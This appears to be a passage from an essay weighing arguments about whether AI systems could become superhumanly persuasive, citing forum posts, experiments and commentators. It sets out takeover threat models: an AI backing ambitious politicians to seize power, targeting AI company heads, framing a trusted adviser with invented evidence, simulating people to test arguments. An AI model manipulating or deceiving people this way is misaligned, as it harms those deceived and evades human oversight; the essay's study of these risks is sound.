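Many writers expect AI systems to become far better at persuasion than those in the experiments. Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay describes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of an AI with "cognitive superpowers", one of which is manipulating human psychology. The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that intelligence can do so much. He is confident that even the greatest intelligence in the universe could not find ten words that would make him kill himself.

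Caplan is probably right that ten words wouldn't be enough to persuade someone, but a recruiter could send ten words every few minutes for a year. *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI wouldn't need magical powers. Lenin, Hitler and Napoleon took over countries with human abilities, so an AI could pick ambitious people and help them do the same. Lenin failed for years until a war gave him an opportunity, and an AI could wait too. It could back many people at once and put more effort into those who were making progress.

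That argument assumes that the dictators' skill mattered a great deal, that an AI could supply it, and that there are enough candidates to back. If one ambitious politician in 10,000 ever gains such power, an AI that backed 100 of them at ordinary odds would have only a 1% chance of seeing one succeed, so it would have to improve their odds greatly. Rivals, police and other AI systems would have years to notice that somebody was helping these politicians.

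The post also suggests that the heads of AI companies would be the first targets, and easy ones, because they already expect good things from AI. But recruiting a particular person is much harder than recruiting whoever happens to say yes. An executive who thinks highly of an AI might well take its advice, but would be less likely to follow advice that went against the company's interests, and colleagues could object.

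The sceptical forum post *Levels of superpersuasion* compares an AI limited to text with a superhuman chess program playing with half its pieces. The program might lose to a mediocre player because intelligence can't always make up for missing resources. A person can close the laptop, and an AI without money can't offer a salary or a romantic trip. The author would be surprised if AI could do more than match the persuasiveness of history's most charismatic leaders while reaching large numbers of people and adapting to each of them. The author thinks even those leaders depended heavily on their circumstances. Rasputin influenced a Russian royal couple who were desperate to help their sick son, but less gullible people murdered him.

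The author also dismisses the AI-box experiments, because the gatekeepers knew they were writing to Yudkowsky and not guarding a dangerous AI. The author points out that real prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison. That comparison is fair for people whose job is to refuse, but it is less reassuring about the millions of people who don't have that job.

Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist interviewed by 80,000 Hours, argues that people are, if anything, too hard to influence, and that religious leaders, politicians and advertisers almost never change public opinion by much. The fading effects in the 2026 experiments fit this view. But a recruiter doesn't need to change public opinion, and a few people may be easy to recruit even if most are hard to influence.

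One commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* adds that AI should find it harder to surpass humans at persuasion than at mathematics, because evolution has been improving human persuasion for a long time. AI has now surpassed expert humans in short typed arguments, so this can't be a barrier to all persuasion, but it may still apply to the skills cult leaders use face to face.

Another commenter suggests that an AI could simulate a person, try many arguments on the simulation and use the one that worked. Researchers have tried something similar on a small scale. Choosing the most promising of several draft replies added about 2.3 points with freely available models, but only 0.6 with commercial ones. Giving the LLM information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point, but that information was little more than the person's demographics, politics and stated reasons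 for their views. An AI with years of somebody's private messages might do much better, but no published experiment has tested that.

Believers in almost unlimited persuasion must assume that much better models of individual people are possible, and that most people would do nearly anything if they heard the right words. Sceptics must assume that an AI will have little to offer except words, which is already doubtful because AI agents can spend money and many people ask chatbots for advice about their lives. *Levels of superpersuasion* concedes that an AI could gain great influence by running a company or government better than humans can, without being especially persuasive.

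The forum post *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* takes a position in between. It suggests that an AI might convince an official that a trusted adviser was a traitor, even if it couldn't convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. According to the post, an AI probably wouldn't need that much power to reach its goals. Turning an official against an adviser wouldn't require superhuman eloquence if the AI already supplied the official's information and could invent the evidence. In some ways this would suit an AI better than recruitment, since the official would believe they were doing their job properly and would have no secret to keep. The official could still ask the adviser, or have someone else check the evidence.

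Everyone in this dispute also has to assume something about how quickly people adapt. Suppose an AI contacts the same number of people every month, and warnings halve its conversion rate each month. Its total will never exceed twice the number it recruited in the first month. If people don't adapt, it will keep recruiting the same number every month. An AI could try to beat the warnings by contacting everyone in the first week, but police, platforms and journalists would find it much easier to notice thousands of people receiving similar approaches at once.
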